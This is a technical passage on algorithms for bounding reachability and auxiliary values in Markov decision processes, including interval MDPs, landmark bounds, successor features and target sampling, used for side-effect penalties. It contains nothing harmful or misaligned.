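When outcomes are certain, one search handles all targets together. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) gives strong reasons to doubt that something similar is possible when outcomes are random. It studies the coverage problem, the problem of deciding whether an agent can reach each of k targets from a given starting state with probability 1, using a separate policy for each target.

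In a deterministic model, one breadth-first search answers this. In an MDP with m transitions, their method finds the maximal end components once and then does work proportional to m for each target, so k targets take about k × m operations in total. For 10,000 targets and 150,000 transitions, that is on the order of 1.5 × 10⁹ operations. They prove that no algorithm can improve on k × m by a polynomial factor unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Smaller savings, such as a logarithmic factor, remain possible. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) presents the same lower bounds.

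For models with few transitions per state, the proof starts from the orthogonal vectors problem. The input is two lists of N strings of zeros and ones, and the question is whether some string from the first list and some string from the second never have a 1 in the same position. All known methods take roughly N² steps when the strings are long enough. Chatterjee and colleagues turn the two lists into an MDP:

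1. The start state leads at random to one of the strings in the first list.
2. From there, the agent chooses a position in which that string has a 1.
3. From the position, the agent moves to any string in the second list that also has a 1 there. These strings are the targets.

The agent can reach a target with probability 1 if and only if the target shares a 1 with every string in the first list. A fast algorithm for the coverage problem would therefore also solve orthogonal vectors quickly. The model contains only one random state, so having few random actions does not by itself make the problem easy. A separate proof for models with many transitions per state rules out only combinatorial algorithms, which do not use fast matrix multiplication.

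The theorem concerns reachability with probability 1, but the same construction works for discounted values. Every successful run takes exactly three steps, so if all first-list strings are equally likely, a target's reachability is γ_r³ times the fraction of those strings that have a 1 in common with it. We could therefore tell from the exact values whether any fraction is below 1. The argument extends to relative reachability if we add a baseline state from which every target is reached with certainty in exactly three steps, because we could then tell the same thing from the total loss.

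In this construction, one missing string lowers a target's reachability by only γ_r³/N, which is too small to detect with an interval 0.01 wide if N is large. The proof therefore leaves open whether approximate bounds for all targets could take much less computation than k × m. The proof also covers only the worst case, and real models often have structure that a program can use.

Chatterjee and colleagues can test whether the agent can visit all targets in a given order within one run, without spending time m on each target. This doesn't help here because the test can fail even when every target is reachable from the start. For example, a robot may be able to reach both Broken and Shelf from the start, but once it has visited Broken it can never visit Shelf.

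### Policy iteration and linear programming

Switching to another exact method still leaves the total computation multiplied by the number of targets, and it usually increases the computation for each target. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (Wang, 2017) lists the best known worst-case running times for solving one discounted MDP. In the table below, n is the number of states, a the number of actions per state, and L the number of bits needed to write down the model. The formulas omit constant factors, and the one for linear programming also omits logarithmic factors.

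| Method | Worst-case cost for one target or reward |
|---|---|
| Value iteration, to within ε | n²a × log(1/((1−γ)ε)) / (1−γ) |
| Policy iteration | n⁴a² × log(1/(1−γ)) / (1−γ) |
| Linear programming | n^2.5 × a × L |

The n²a in the first row assumes that every action can lead to every state. If a program stores only the possible transitions, the number of those transitions replaces n²a, which here means 150,000 instead of 5 × 10⁸.

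Each round of policy iteration computes the values of a whole policy. According to Littman and colleagues, doing this by solving a system of linear equations takes n³ operations. For 10,000 states that is 10¹², almost 6,000 times what value iteration needs for an entire target at γ_r = 0.996. The two become comparable only at about γ_r = 0.999999. Policy iteration is still worth trying when γ_r is very close to 1, because it often needs few rounds and equation solvers that exploit the small number of transitions can be much faster.

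The program should then improve the policy in all states at once. Littman and colleagues describe a family of models with n states in which improving the policy only in the lowest-numbered state where it can be improved goes through 2^(n/2−2) policies, or 262,144 for 40 states.

In 1995 they also wrote that no known algorithm solved MDPs in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. Wang reports that Ye has since proved such a bound for policy iteration, although it still depends on the discount factor through 1/(1−γ). The result matters for theory but doesn't mean that policy iteration takes less computation than the alternatives here.

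Linear programming would need 10,000 variables and 50,000 constraints for each target. Wang's randomised method avoids reading the whole model repeatedly, but its running time contains the factor 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.996. A faster version assumes that the process stays ergodic under every policy, which excludes models where an object can break permanently. Both versions return a policy that is near-optimal with high probability, but side-effect measures need bounds on values.

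### Bounds from a few landmark states

The largest sound savings come from solving a few targets and inferring bounds for the rest. Let the agent travel from x to y by the best policy for y, and from there to z by the best policy for z. The expected discounts multiply, and going through y cannot be better than the best way of reaching z, so

R(x;z) ≥ R(x;y) × R(y;z).

We call y a landmark. Solving for y as a target gives the first factor for every x. A lower bound on the second factor, R(y;z), must come from elsewhere, such as a path search from y or the exact value of a fixed policy.

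The upper bound needs only the solved landmark. Applying the same inequality to a trip from x to y by way of z gives R(x;y) ≥ R(x;z) × R(z;y), and therefore

R(x;z) ≤ R(x;y) / R(z;y).

In the shelf world, solving the target Shelf shows that R(Broken;Floor) ≤ 0/0.791 = 0, because if the robot could get a broken object to an intact state on the floor, it could also get it back to the shelf. For R(Shelf;Floor), the formula gives a bound of 1/0.791, which is useless because it is above 1.

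Another bound, R(x;z) ≤ R(y;z)/R(y;x), uses reachability from the landmark instead of to it. It is useful when the program has already run the searches above from that landmark. When only bounds are available, each formula needs an upper bound in the numerator and a lower bound in the denominator.

The tightness of the bounds depends on the choice of landmarks. In a corridor of 21 squares with deterministic moves, solving the two end squares gives exact upper bounds for every pair, but lower bounds that go through an end square can be loose. Moving from square 11 to square 12 by way of square 1 takes 21 steps instead of one, so at γ_r = 0.9 the lower bound is 0.109, while the true value is 0.9.

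#### The baseline state as a landmark

For a single penalty, the baseline state b is a natural landmark. The agent can first return to b and then do whatever it could have done from there, so R(x;z) ≥ R(x;b) × R(b;z). The loss of any target z is therefore at most

(1 − R(x;b)) × R(b;z) ≤ 1 − R(x;b).

If every loss is at most 1 − R(x;b), their average is too. Solving one target therefore gives an upper bound on the whole penalty, and takes 1.7 × 10⁸ operations instead of 1.7 × 10¹². For "place", the bound is 0.209 and the exact penalty is 0.070.

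This works well for actions that are easy to undo. At γ_r = 0.996, if the agent can return to the baseline state with certainty in at most 12 steps, R(x;b) is at least 0.953, and the action meets a limit of 0.05. If the agent cannot return, the bound is 1. The quantity 1 − R(x;b) is the unreachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues rejected because it treats all irreversible actions alike. That makes it a poor penalty, but it is still a sound first test, and the program can run the full computation only on actions that fail it.

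The full computation can also stop early. No loss is negative, so the sum of the losses for the targets solved so far, divided by the total number of states, is a lower bound on the penalty. If 600 of the 10,000 targets each have a loss of at least 0.9, the penalty is at least 0.054, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 regardless of the other 9,400 losses.

#### One landmark for a group of nearby targets

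When the agent can travel between y and z quickly in both directions, solving y bounds z from both sides. If R(y;z) and R(z;y) are both at least q, the two landmark inequalities give

q × R(x;y) ≤ R(x;z) ≤ R(x;y)/q.

Suppose the 10,000 states combine 100 robot positions on a 10 × 10 grid with 100 arrangements of objects, and the robot can always move between positions without disturbing the objects. With one landmark per arrangement, near the centre of the grid, every other position is at most ten steps away, so q is at least 0.996¹⁰ = 0.961. If R(x;y) is 0.9, the bounds for every other position lie between 0.864 and 0.937. With four landmarks per arrangement, the distance is at most four steps and the bounds lie between 0.885 and 0.915, and the program solves 400 targets instead of 10,000.

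Such intervals may still be too wide for the penalty, because each loss is a difference between two of them. With four landmarks per arrangement, a harmless action can appear to cause a loss of up to 0.03 for a target with a reachability of 0.9. With one landmark, the apparent loss can reach 0.07, which is above the limit of 0.05.

Landmark bounds can also serve as starting vectors for ordinary sweeps on the target z. The bounds remain sound after each sweep, and the program needs fewer sweeps because the gap is already small. With four landmarks per arrangement, each solved to a gap of 0.01, any other target in the same arrangement reaches a gap of 0.01 after about 355 further sweeps, compared with 1,149 from the usual starting vectors.

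At γ_r = 1, travel time doesn't matter, and q is exactly 1 for any two states in the same end component, so all states in that component are equally reachable from any given state. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore needs only one target per maximal end component, plus one for each state outside them. In the grid example, this is at most 100 computations, and the results for the remaining targets follow exactly.

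### Sharing bounds between rewards

Auxiliary rewards can share results too, because all of them concern the same model. Fix a policy π and a starting state x, and let μ_π(s) be the expected discounted number of steps that the agent spends in state s. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's value is the sum of μ_π(s) × r(s) over all states. The optimal value is the largest such sum over all policies:

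V_r(x) = max_π Σ_s μ_π(s) r(s).

The numbers μ_π do not depend on the reward, so once a program has computed them for a policy, it can calculate that policy's value under any new reward with one weighted sum. The result is a sound lower bound on the optimal value for that reward, because no policy's value exceeds the optimal one.

In the shelf world at γ = 0.9, the best policy for the indicator reward of Shelf lifts the object from the floor and then waits. Starting from Floor, it spends 7.912 discounted steps in Shelf, 1.099 in Floor and 0.989 in Broken, which add up to 10. Now take the random reward from the earlier example, with 0.9 for Shelf, 0.4 for Floor and 0.7 for Broken. The old policy earns

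0.9 × 7.912 + 0.4 × 1.099 + 0.7 × 0.989 ≈ 8.253.

This is also the optimal value, because the same policy happens to be best for the new reward.

When there are many states, storing μ_π for each starting state takes 10⁸ numbers per policy. Successor features avoid this if every reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the state, such as "vase intact" or "door closed". For each state and action, the program stores the expected discounted total of each feature under the old policy. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the old policy's value under a new reward is then the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its new weight. If the program stores only bounds on the totals, a lower bound on the value must use the upper bound for any feature with a negative weight.

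With several old policies, the program can use the highest of their values in each state as a lower bound. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines the policies into one that picks the action with the highest value under any of them. The combined policy performs at least as well as every old one, so evaluating it may give a higher lower bound. The paper also shows that the combined policy falls short of the optimum by at most a multiple of the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights already solved.

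#### Upper bounds for a new reward

The convexity of V_r in r gives upper bounds, which old policies can't provide because a policy the program never tried might do better. V_r is convex because it is a maximum of sums that are linear in the reward. If a new reward is a mixture of solved rewards, its optimal value is therefore at most the same mixture of their optimal values. The inequality also holds when the weights don't add up to 1, as long as none is negative.

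The bound can be loose because it combines values that no single policy achieves together. If we write the random reward as the sum of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 times the three indicator rewards, the upper bound for Floor is 14.4, but no state yields more than 0.9 per step, so the value cannot exceed 9.

A better choice uses two more facts: raising a reward never lowers the optimal value, and adding a constant c to every reward raises the optimal value by exactly c/(1−γ). The random reward never exceeds 0.7 plus 0.2 times the indicator of Shelf, so its optimal value from Floor is at most 7 + 0.2 × 7.912, which is below 8.583. The old policy gives a lower bound of 8.252, so the value is between 8.252 and 8.583, and finding this range takes no sweeps for the new reward.

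The same two facts bound the effect of revising a reward. The change in the optimal value lies between the smallest and the largest change in the reward, each divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.996, raising some rewards by up to 0.01 raises each value by at most 2.5. Starting from this interval, the program needs about 1,380 sweeps instead of 2,527 to reach a gap of 0.01. The bound is useless if the old and new rewards are unrelated. Two reward functions with values drawn at random from [0,1] for 10,000 states almost certainly differ by nearly 1 in some state, which gives a bound of nearly 250, the whole range of possible values.

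*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) bounds the best possible performance in a new task and uses the bounds to decide whether stored policies are good enough or the agent should learn a new one. A program computing auxiliary values must likewise either accept the interval inferred from earlier rewards or sweep. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) chooses which task to solve next by giving priority to those where an optimistic upper bound exceeds the value of the known policies by the most.

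*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) represents all policies as a single convex set of matrices. A program could read the optimal value of any new reward from that set, but would first have to compute the set.

Sharing computation isn't worthwhile for the thirty random rewards of Turner and colleagues, because the rewards have little in common and solving them separately takes seconds. Sharing is useful when a designer tries many versions of similar rewards or the model is much larger. The designer could also supply fewer rewards. Five were enough in one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, and five rewards define a complete penalty of their own, with bounds as sound as for thirty.

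#### Targets that are similar to one another

The bound on revised rewards also applies to a variant of reachability for large state spaces. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for being near the target y, with a reward of e^(−δ(s,y)) in state s, where δ measures the distance between states. The similarity-based reachability is (1−γ_r) times the optimal value of this reward.

If δ obeys the triangle inequality, the rewards for two targets y and z differ by at most 1 − e^(−δ(y,z)) in any state. Their values then differ by at most that amount divided by 1−γ_r. Reachability is the value multiplied by 1−γ_r, so the two reachabilities differ by at most 1 − e^(−δ(y,z)). If every state is within distance 0.02 of some representative target, computing reachability for the representatives alone therefore gives every reachability to within 0.02 and every loss to within 0.04.

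This bound applies only to the similarity-based measure. Krakovna and colleagues show that this measure becomes ordinary reachability when only the exact target earns credit, but their proof requires that the agent can stay at the target once it arrives. That condition fails if the shelf tilts, and the two measures then differ.

### Sampling the targets

A program can also solve a random sample of targets and average their losses. Every loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality says how large the sample must be. To be within ε of the true average with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to draw

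ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

targets. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 26,492, however many states the model has.

Sampling 26,492 targets is pointless in the model with 10,000 states, because solving every target takes less computation and gives a certain result. An error of ±0.05 requires only 1,060 targets, but that error is as large as the limit in the shelf example. In a model with a million states, sampling 26,492 targets reduces the computation by a factor of 38. Sampling helps most in models that are too large to solve for every target but small enough to sweep thousands of times.

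The result is weaker than a sound bound because the average loss is within 0.01 of the estimate for 99% of samples, and the result doesn't show whether this sample is one of the other 1%. The program must also allow for the gap between the bounds on each sampled target. To get an upper limit on the penalty, it averages the upper bounds on the losses and adds ε.

The 99% probability applies to one penalty chosen independently of the sample. If an agent compares the penalties of all 50,000 state–action pairs on the same sample, it may choose an action whose penalty looks small only because the sample left out states that the action damages. Making all 50,000 estimates accurate at once with 99% probability takes 80,591 targets. With a new sample drawn after the agent chooses its action, 26,492 targets are enough for that action.

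If some states matter more than others, the program can draw targets in proportion to their weights, and the same formula gives the error of the weighted average. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the full set of states with a representative set and learning a separate policy for each representative. The average loss over the representatives gives no guarantee about relative reachability unless they are sampled randomly or landmark inequalities connect them to the other states. The learned policies are still useful because their exact values in the model are lower bounds on reachability.

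### Learned values and calibrated penalties

When a model has too many states to list, a neural network can estimate the auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues did this in 2020 in SafeLife, a collection of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, and their agent avoided many side effects with only one auxiliary reward. However, a network's estimate may be too high or too low by any amount, so it doesn't bound the true value.

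*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the optimal Q-values with arbitrary scores, and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed loss. Its theorem bounds the average loss over a long run of decisions, not the error of any score, so it can't support a claim about what the agent can still achieve after a particular action.

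## When transition probabilities are known only as intervals

The bounds in the previous sections assume exact transition probabilities. But we don't know exactly how often a robot will break an object it lifts, and a lower bound that is sound if lifting succeeds with probability 0.8 may be false if the true probability is 0.75. An interval MDP instead gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. Ordinary sweeps, with one extra step per update, then produce bounds that hold for every model within these limits.

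### Interval MDPs

*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) uses the definition of interval Markov decision processes that Givan, Leach and Dean introduced in 2000. For every state, action and next state, the model has a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability. A distribution over next states is feasible if every probability lies within its limits. For each state and action, the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, because otherwise no distribution would be feasible.

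In the shelf world, suppose only "lift" is uncertain:

| Outcome of "lift" | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Floor | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Broken | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The definition lets the transition probabilities for each state-action pair vary independently of those for other pairs, an assumption called rectangularity. This assumption often fails in practice because one unknown cause affects several actions. Suppose a robot has to slide a box twice, and friction makes the first slide succeed with probability θ and the second with probability 1−θ, where θ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Both slides succeed with probability θ(1−θ), which is between 0.21 and 0.25. An interval MDP lets the two probabilities vary separately between 0.3 and 0.7, so it allows anything from 0.09 to 0.49. The wider range still contains the true value, so the bounds remain sound but become looser.

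### Pessimistic and optimistic values

The pessimistic value of a state is the best the agent can secure when an imagined opponent, usually called the environment, picks the worst feasible distribution after each action. The optimistic value is the best the agent can achieve when the environment picks the most favourable one. For reachability, the two updates are

(T⁻v)(x) = γ_r max_a min_p Σ_z p(z) v(z),

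(T⁺v)(x) = γ_r max_a max_p Σ_z p(z) v(z),

where p runs over the feasible distributions for x and a, and the target's entry stays at 1. For an auxiliary reward, the program adds r(x,a) inside the maximum over actions, as before.

To see that these updates give sound bounds, take any model M within the limits, with Bellman operator T_M and exact value V_M. M's own distributions are feasible, so T⁻v ≤ T_M v ≤ T⁺v for every vector v. If L ≤ V_M before a sweep, then

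T⁻L ≤ T_M L ≤ T_M V_M = V_M

after it. In the same way, T⁺ keeps an upper vector U above V_M. Starting from 0 and 1, the two vectors therefore enclose the true reachability after any number of sweeps, whichever model is the true one.

When γ_r is below 1, both updates are contractions, so L converges to the pessimistic value and U to the optimistic value. Neither limit can be tightened, because each is the exact value of some model within the intervals. For the pessimistic value, that model uses the minimizing distribution for each state and action.

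If L starts at 0, the policy that picks the maximising action in each state achieves at least L in every model whose transition probabilities lie within the intervals, so the agent doesn't need to know which model is true to guarantee this value.

The pessimistic value still holds if the probabilities change over time within their intervals, for example as a gripper wears out and fails more often. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves for undiscounted rewards that an environment that can change the probabilities at every step does no more harm than one that must fix them at the start. The same is true with discounting.

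### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

Each update needs the smallest or largest average of v over all feasible distributions. A simple procedure finds it:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current values, lowest first for the pessimistic update and highest first for the optimistic one.
2. Give each next state its lower limit, and subtract the total from 1 to find how much probability is left.
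3. Go through the sorted list and raise each next state to its upper limit until nothing is left. The last one raised may get only part of the increase.

The result is optimal because, from any other feasible distribution, we can move probability from a higher-valued state to a lower-valued one without raising the average. In the optimistic case, we can move probability the other way without lowering the average.

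For "lift" with Shelf as the target, Shelf has value 1, Broken has value 0, and Floor has a value v between them. The lower limits add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. The pessimistic update first raises Broken from 0.05 to 0.2. The remaining 0.05 goes to Floor, and Shelf stays at 0.7:

v = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.1v), so v = 0.63/0.91 = 0.6923…

The optimistic update gives the whole 0.2 to Shelf:

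v = 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.05v), so v = 0.81/0.955 = 0.8481…

R(Floor;Shelf) is therefore between 0.6923 and 0.8482 in every model the intervals allow. The upper bound is below 0.85, so "place" violates the earlier limit of 0.05 on relative reachability in all of these models.

The order depends on the target. When the target is Broken, breakage is the favourable outcome, and R(Floor;Broken) lies between 0.389 and 0.593. The worst model for reaching Shelf has the highest breakage probability, while the worst model for reaching Broken has the lowest. Pessimistic values for different targets can therefore come from different models, which matters when a penalty combines them.

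Sorting is much faster than checking every corner of the set of feasible distributions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 2k+1 possible next states and (2k+1) × C(2k,k) corners, where C(2k,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. With 21 next states, the set has almost 3.9 million corners, but the procedure above only has to sort 21 numbers.

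### What more sweeps can and cannot narrow

The following table shows the first sweeps for R(Floor;Shelf), with the upper entry for Broken already set to 0.

| Sweep | Lower bound (T⁻) | Upper bound (T⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6300 | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 0.6867 | 0.8505 |
| 3 | 0.6918 | 0.8483 |
| 4 | 0.6922 | 0.8482 |
| 5 | 0.6923 | 0.8482 |

The gap stops shrinking at about 0.156. A program that waits for it to fall below 0.01 will never stop.

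To decide when to stop sweeping, the program can sweep a third vector that starts at 1 but uses the pessimistic update, which gives an upper bound on the pessimistic value. After five sweeps this bound is 0.6927, so the pessimistic value is between 0.6923 and 0.6927, and more sweeps can raise the lower bound by at most 0.0004. Similarly, a fourth vector that starts at 0 and uses the optimistic update limits how much the upper bound can still fall. The remaining gap between the bounds comes from uncertainty about the model, and only better data can reduce it.

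How much new data raises the lower bound on R(Floor;Shelf) depends on which interval it narrows. If further trials lowered the upper limit on the probability of Broken from 0.2 to 0.1, the bound would rise from 0.692 to 0.780. Learning that the probability of staying on the floor is exactly 0.1 wouldn't raise the bound, because the worst feasible distribution already has that value.

### Where the intervals come from

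Some limits come from engineering. For example, a manufacturer may certify that a gripper breaks at most one object in twenty. The bounds are then as reliable as the certificate. Intervals also arise when a program groups states to make a smaller model.

Other intervals come from independent trials of an action in a state. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the number of targets to sample, also gives the number of trials n that brings an observed frequency within ε of the true probability. However, a bound on reachability needs all the intervals to be correct at once. If the model has m uncertain transitions, each interval may fail with probability at most δ/m, so that the probability of any failure is at most δ. This works even if the failures are related. The number of trials is then

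n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

"Lift" has three outcomes. Suppose the observed frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and δ = 0.01.

| Number of lifts | ε | Bounds on R(Floor;Shelf) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.05 | 0.7417 to 0.8407 |
| 31,985 | 0.01 | 0.7813 to 0.8011 |

Making the range five times narrower takes 25 times as many lifts. The number of trials grows much more slowly with the number of transitions, m, because m appears only inside the logarithm. For the model with 150,000 transitions from the previous section, ε = 0.05 requires 3,444 trials per state and action instead of 1,280.

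But with 50,000 combinations of state and action, this adds up to 172 million trials. The designer can reduce the number by assuming that an action works the same way in many states. If the whole model depends on only 20 random mechanisms with three outcomes each, 1,879 trials per mechanism are enough, or 37,580 in total. The guarantee then holds only if this assumption is correct. If lifting breaks more objects near the wall than elsewhere, the pooled interval may contain neither breakage probability.

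If all the intervals are correct, every bound computed from them is correct too. The 99% confidence therefore covers all targets, auxiliary rewards and actions together, however many the program computes. By contrast, when the targets were sampled, comparing many penalties required a larger sample. The formula assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply as it stands if someone keeps adding trials until the interval looks good.

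Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare outcomes, which are often the ones that matter for side effects. If none of 1,000 lifts breaks the object, it gives an upper limit of 0.048 on the breakage probability at 99% confidence. The exact binomial limit is 0.0046, the breakage probability at which 1,000 intact lifts would have a 1% chance of occurring.

Small probabilities can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the robot carries an object for 100 steps and breaks it at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002. The probability of arriving with the object intact is then between 0.818 and 0.905. Establishing this interval for the breakage probability would take about 10.6 million trials with Hoeffding's inequality, or roughly 40,000 with exact binomial limits.

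### The cruder bound from a single model error

Instead of an interval for each transition, some analyses use one number for the error of the whole model. Suppose that for every action in every state, the estimated probability of any set of next states is within τ of the true one. Reachabilities lie between 0 and 1, so replacing the estimated distribution with the true one changes the average over next states by at most τ and the updated value by at most γτ. The following sweeps carry this error along and add new ones, so the total error is at most

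γτ + γ²τ + γ³τ + … = γτ/(1−γ).

This is a version of the simulation lemma. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 1/(1−γ), so the bound is γτ/(1−γ)².

In the shelf example, the feasible distributions for "lift" differ from the estimate (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) by up to τ = 0.1. At γ_r = 0.9, the lemma bounds the error by 0.9. R(Floor;Shelf) is 0.791 in the estimated model, so this bound allows every value from 0 to 1.

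The lemma is so loose here because it assumes an error at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 10. The interval method accounts for how often the robot takes each uncertain action. The expected discounted number of lifts before the object is back on the shelf or broken is only 1.0989. Multiplying this by 0.9 × 0.1 gives 0.0989, which is the distance from 0.7912 to the pessimistic value of 0.6923.

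The lemma is still useful as a quick check when the model is very accurate. It uses only the values from the estimated model. With τ = 0.001 and γ_r = 0.9, the error in any reachability is at most 0.009. With the same τ and γ_r = 0.996, the bound is 0.249.

### Undiscounted reachability as a game

At γ_r = 1, the program must again remove "wait" and merge larger end components so that upper vectors don't get stuck. In the shelf world, the remaining equations are v = 0.7 + 0.1v and v = 0.9 + 0.05v, so the probability of getting the object back on the shelf is between 0.777 and 0.948.

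For the general case, researchers turn the interval MDP into a stochastic game between an agent and an environment with opposite goals. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses a feasible distribution, and chance selects the next state. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games*, prove that it is enough to consider a finite game in which the environment chooses only corners of the feasible set, because choosing randomly among the corners can produce any other feasible distribution. Their program builds this game explicitly, which can take a lot of memory because the number of corners may grow exponentially. In tests by Meggendorfer and colleagues, it ran out of memory on a model with only 100 states.

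Meggendorfer and colleagues use the theory of these games without building them. For intervals, the sorting procedure finds the environment's best move during each update. Their method for a guaranteed result has three stages:

1. Merge the end components.
2. Sweep a lower and an upper vector, both with the pessimistic update.
3. Stop when the gap between them is at most ε.

The last condition bounds the error in the pessimistic value, so it doesn't depend on the width of the intervals. Their Java prototype replaces the fixed upper vector with the guess-and-check approach of optimistic value iteration because it is faster in practice.

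The table gives some of the solving times they report for a desktop computer, excluding the time to build the model. They set ε to 10⁻⁶. PRISM used a stopping rule without a guarantee.

| Model | States | Uncertainty | Prototype | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenlake | 22,500 | intervals | 52 s | 25 s |
| firewire | 46,878 | intervals | 78 s | 111 s |
| brp | 217,155 | intervals | 88 s | 40 s |
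| rabin | 668,836 | maximum distance | 45 s | not supported |
| csma | 1,460,287 | maximum distance | 32 s | not supported |

In the two largest models, the true distribution can be anywhere within a given distance of an estimate, so their times don't directly show how fast the prototype handles intervals. For the largest interval model in the table, which has about 217,000 states, the guarantee only roughly doubled the time.

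Each of these times is for a single property. At 32 seconds per target, computing one side of relative reachability for all 1.46 million targets in the csma model would take about a year and a half. The savings from landmarks and representative targets therefore matter just as much for interval models.

### Intervals that include zero

In the "lift" example, every lower limit is above zero, so all three outcomes remain possible in every model. If a lower limit is zero and the upper limit is positive, the environment can remove the transition. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if it has no such transitions, and unstable otherwise.

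This example, adapted from Meggendorfer and colleagues, shows the difference. A robot can be in position A or B. Leaving from A reaches the target with probability 0.4, and leaving from B with probability 0.8. The robot can also try to move, which leads to A or B, each with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Without discounting, the pessimistic value of B is 0.8. The pessimistic value of A is only 0.4, because the environment can send the robot back to A every time it tries to move.

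If the lower limit on the probability of moving from A to B is 0.001 instead of 0, the robot can keep trying until it succeeds, so the pessimistic value of A jumps to 0.8. A program that merges A and B into one state is correct in this case, but with a lower limit of 0 it would report a false lower bound of 0.8 for A.

Graph search has the same problem in an unstable model, where the possible transitions depend on the probabilities the environment chooses. In a stable model, every feasible choice gives the same possible transitions, so the program can find end components and states with reachability 0 or 1 just as in an ordinary MDP.

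Discounting avoids the jump. At γ_r = 0.996, a robot whose attempts to move each succeed with probability 0.001 loses about 80% of B's value while it waits, so it does better to leave from A at once. Both versions then give A a pessimistic value of about 0.398. The updates are contractions even if intervals include zero, so the two-vector method needs no change. The program should count every transition with a positive upper limit as possible when it looks for states whose upper entry it can set to 0.

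Without discounting, a lower-bound vector that starts at 0 and uses the pessimistic update is still sound after every sweep. In the optimistic case, actions and transition probabilities are both chosen to maximize the same value, so the problem is an ordinary MDP in which each choice sets both. To find this MDP's end components, the program must include actions for which some probabilities within the intervals keep every outcome inside the candidate set of states.

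It is harder to know how close the lower vector has come to the pessimistic value. Meggendorfer and colleagues use the current bounds to guess where the environment could trap the agent, then lower the upper values there to the upper value of the agent's best way out. They prove that this method converges for reachability with interval uncertainty.

A simpler test is to fix the distributions that the environment chose in the last pessimistic sweep, which gives one ordinary MDP within the limits. Its reachability cannot be lower than the pessimistic value, so an ordinary sound upper bound for this MDP is also an upper bound on the pessimistic value. The program can stop if this bound is close to L, and otherwise sweep further and try again. A method by Bahmani and colleagues for stable models uses the same idea. It repeatedly solves the MDP for the environment's current choices and then improves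 those choices until it reaches the exact pessimistic value, although the result is no longer exact in floating-point arithmetic.

Their other method, a form of value iteration, returns a sound lower value, but its upper value is not sound. In each sweep it multiplies the upper vector by a factor below 1 to keep it from getting stuck, and it stops when the upper vector falls to or below the lower one. For the probability of getting the object back on the shelf, a factor of 0.99 makes the method stop after 26 sweeps with an "upper value" of 0.770, which is below the pessimistic value of 0.7777….

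Whether a model is stable often depends on how it was built from data. Bahmani and colleagues compare two methods. In the first, the designer knows the system's linear dynamics but not the noise distribution. The dynamics determine which transitions can occur, and with enough samples the lower bounds on their probabilities are all positive. In the second, the designer knows only a bound on how quickly the dynamics change, so the method must allow for transitions that never appeared in the data, and their intervals may start at zero.

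They also say that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every transition the agent has observed gets a positive probability. This assumption is safe only if the agent has observed every possible transition. After 1,000 lifts without a breakage, a model that contains only observed transitions gives breakage a probability of zero. The true probability could be as high as 0.0046, so the interval should be from 0 to 0.0046, which makes the model unstable. Leaving out the transition makes the model easier to solve, but the lower bound on returning the object to the shelf may then be false.

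### What current tools guarantee

Meggendorfer and colleagues criticise PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl for stopping without a guarantee on interval models. Mathiesen and colleagues' description of IntervalMDP.jl confirms this as of 2024. On problems without a time limit, the tool stops when the largest change in a sweep is below a user-chosen tolerance. The main changes listed for PRISM 4.11, the current version, include discounted rewards for MDPs but no guaranteed stopping rule for interval models (PRISM, 2026).

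PRISM's interval iteration option, introduced for MDPs in version 4.4, is the two-vector method for models with exact probabilities. Despite its name, it has no special connection to interval MDPs.

With discounting, the user can add the missing guarantee afterwards, because IntervalMDP.jl returns the last change δ along with the values, and the γδ/(1−γ) rule then bounds the error. Without discounting, a pessimistic value that the tool approaches from below is still a sound lower bound, apart from rounding. But an optimistic value approached from below may not be the upper bound the user wants, because the tool may have stopped below the true value.

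The user can repair such a result by adding a small amount to every undecided entry, capping each entry at 1, and applying one optimistic sweep. If the sweep raises no entry, the new vector is a sound upper bound, by the same argument as in optimistic value iteration.

Other tools may suit some models better. Storm (2024) announced support for interval models and robust value iteration in version 1.9.0. *IMPaCT* builds and solves interval models of continuous systems, and uses interval iteration to guarantee convergence for problems without a time limit (*IMPaCT*, 2024).

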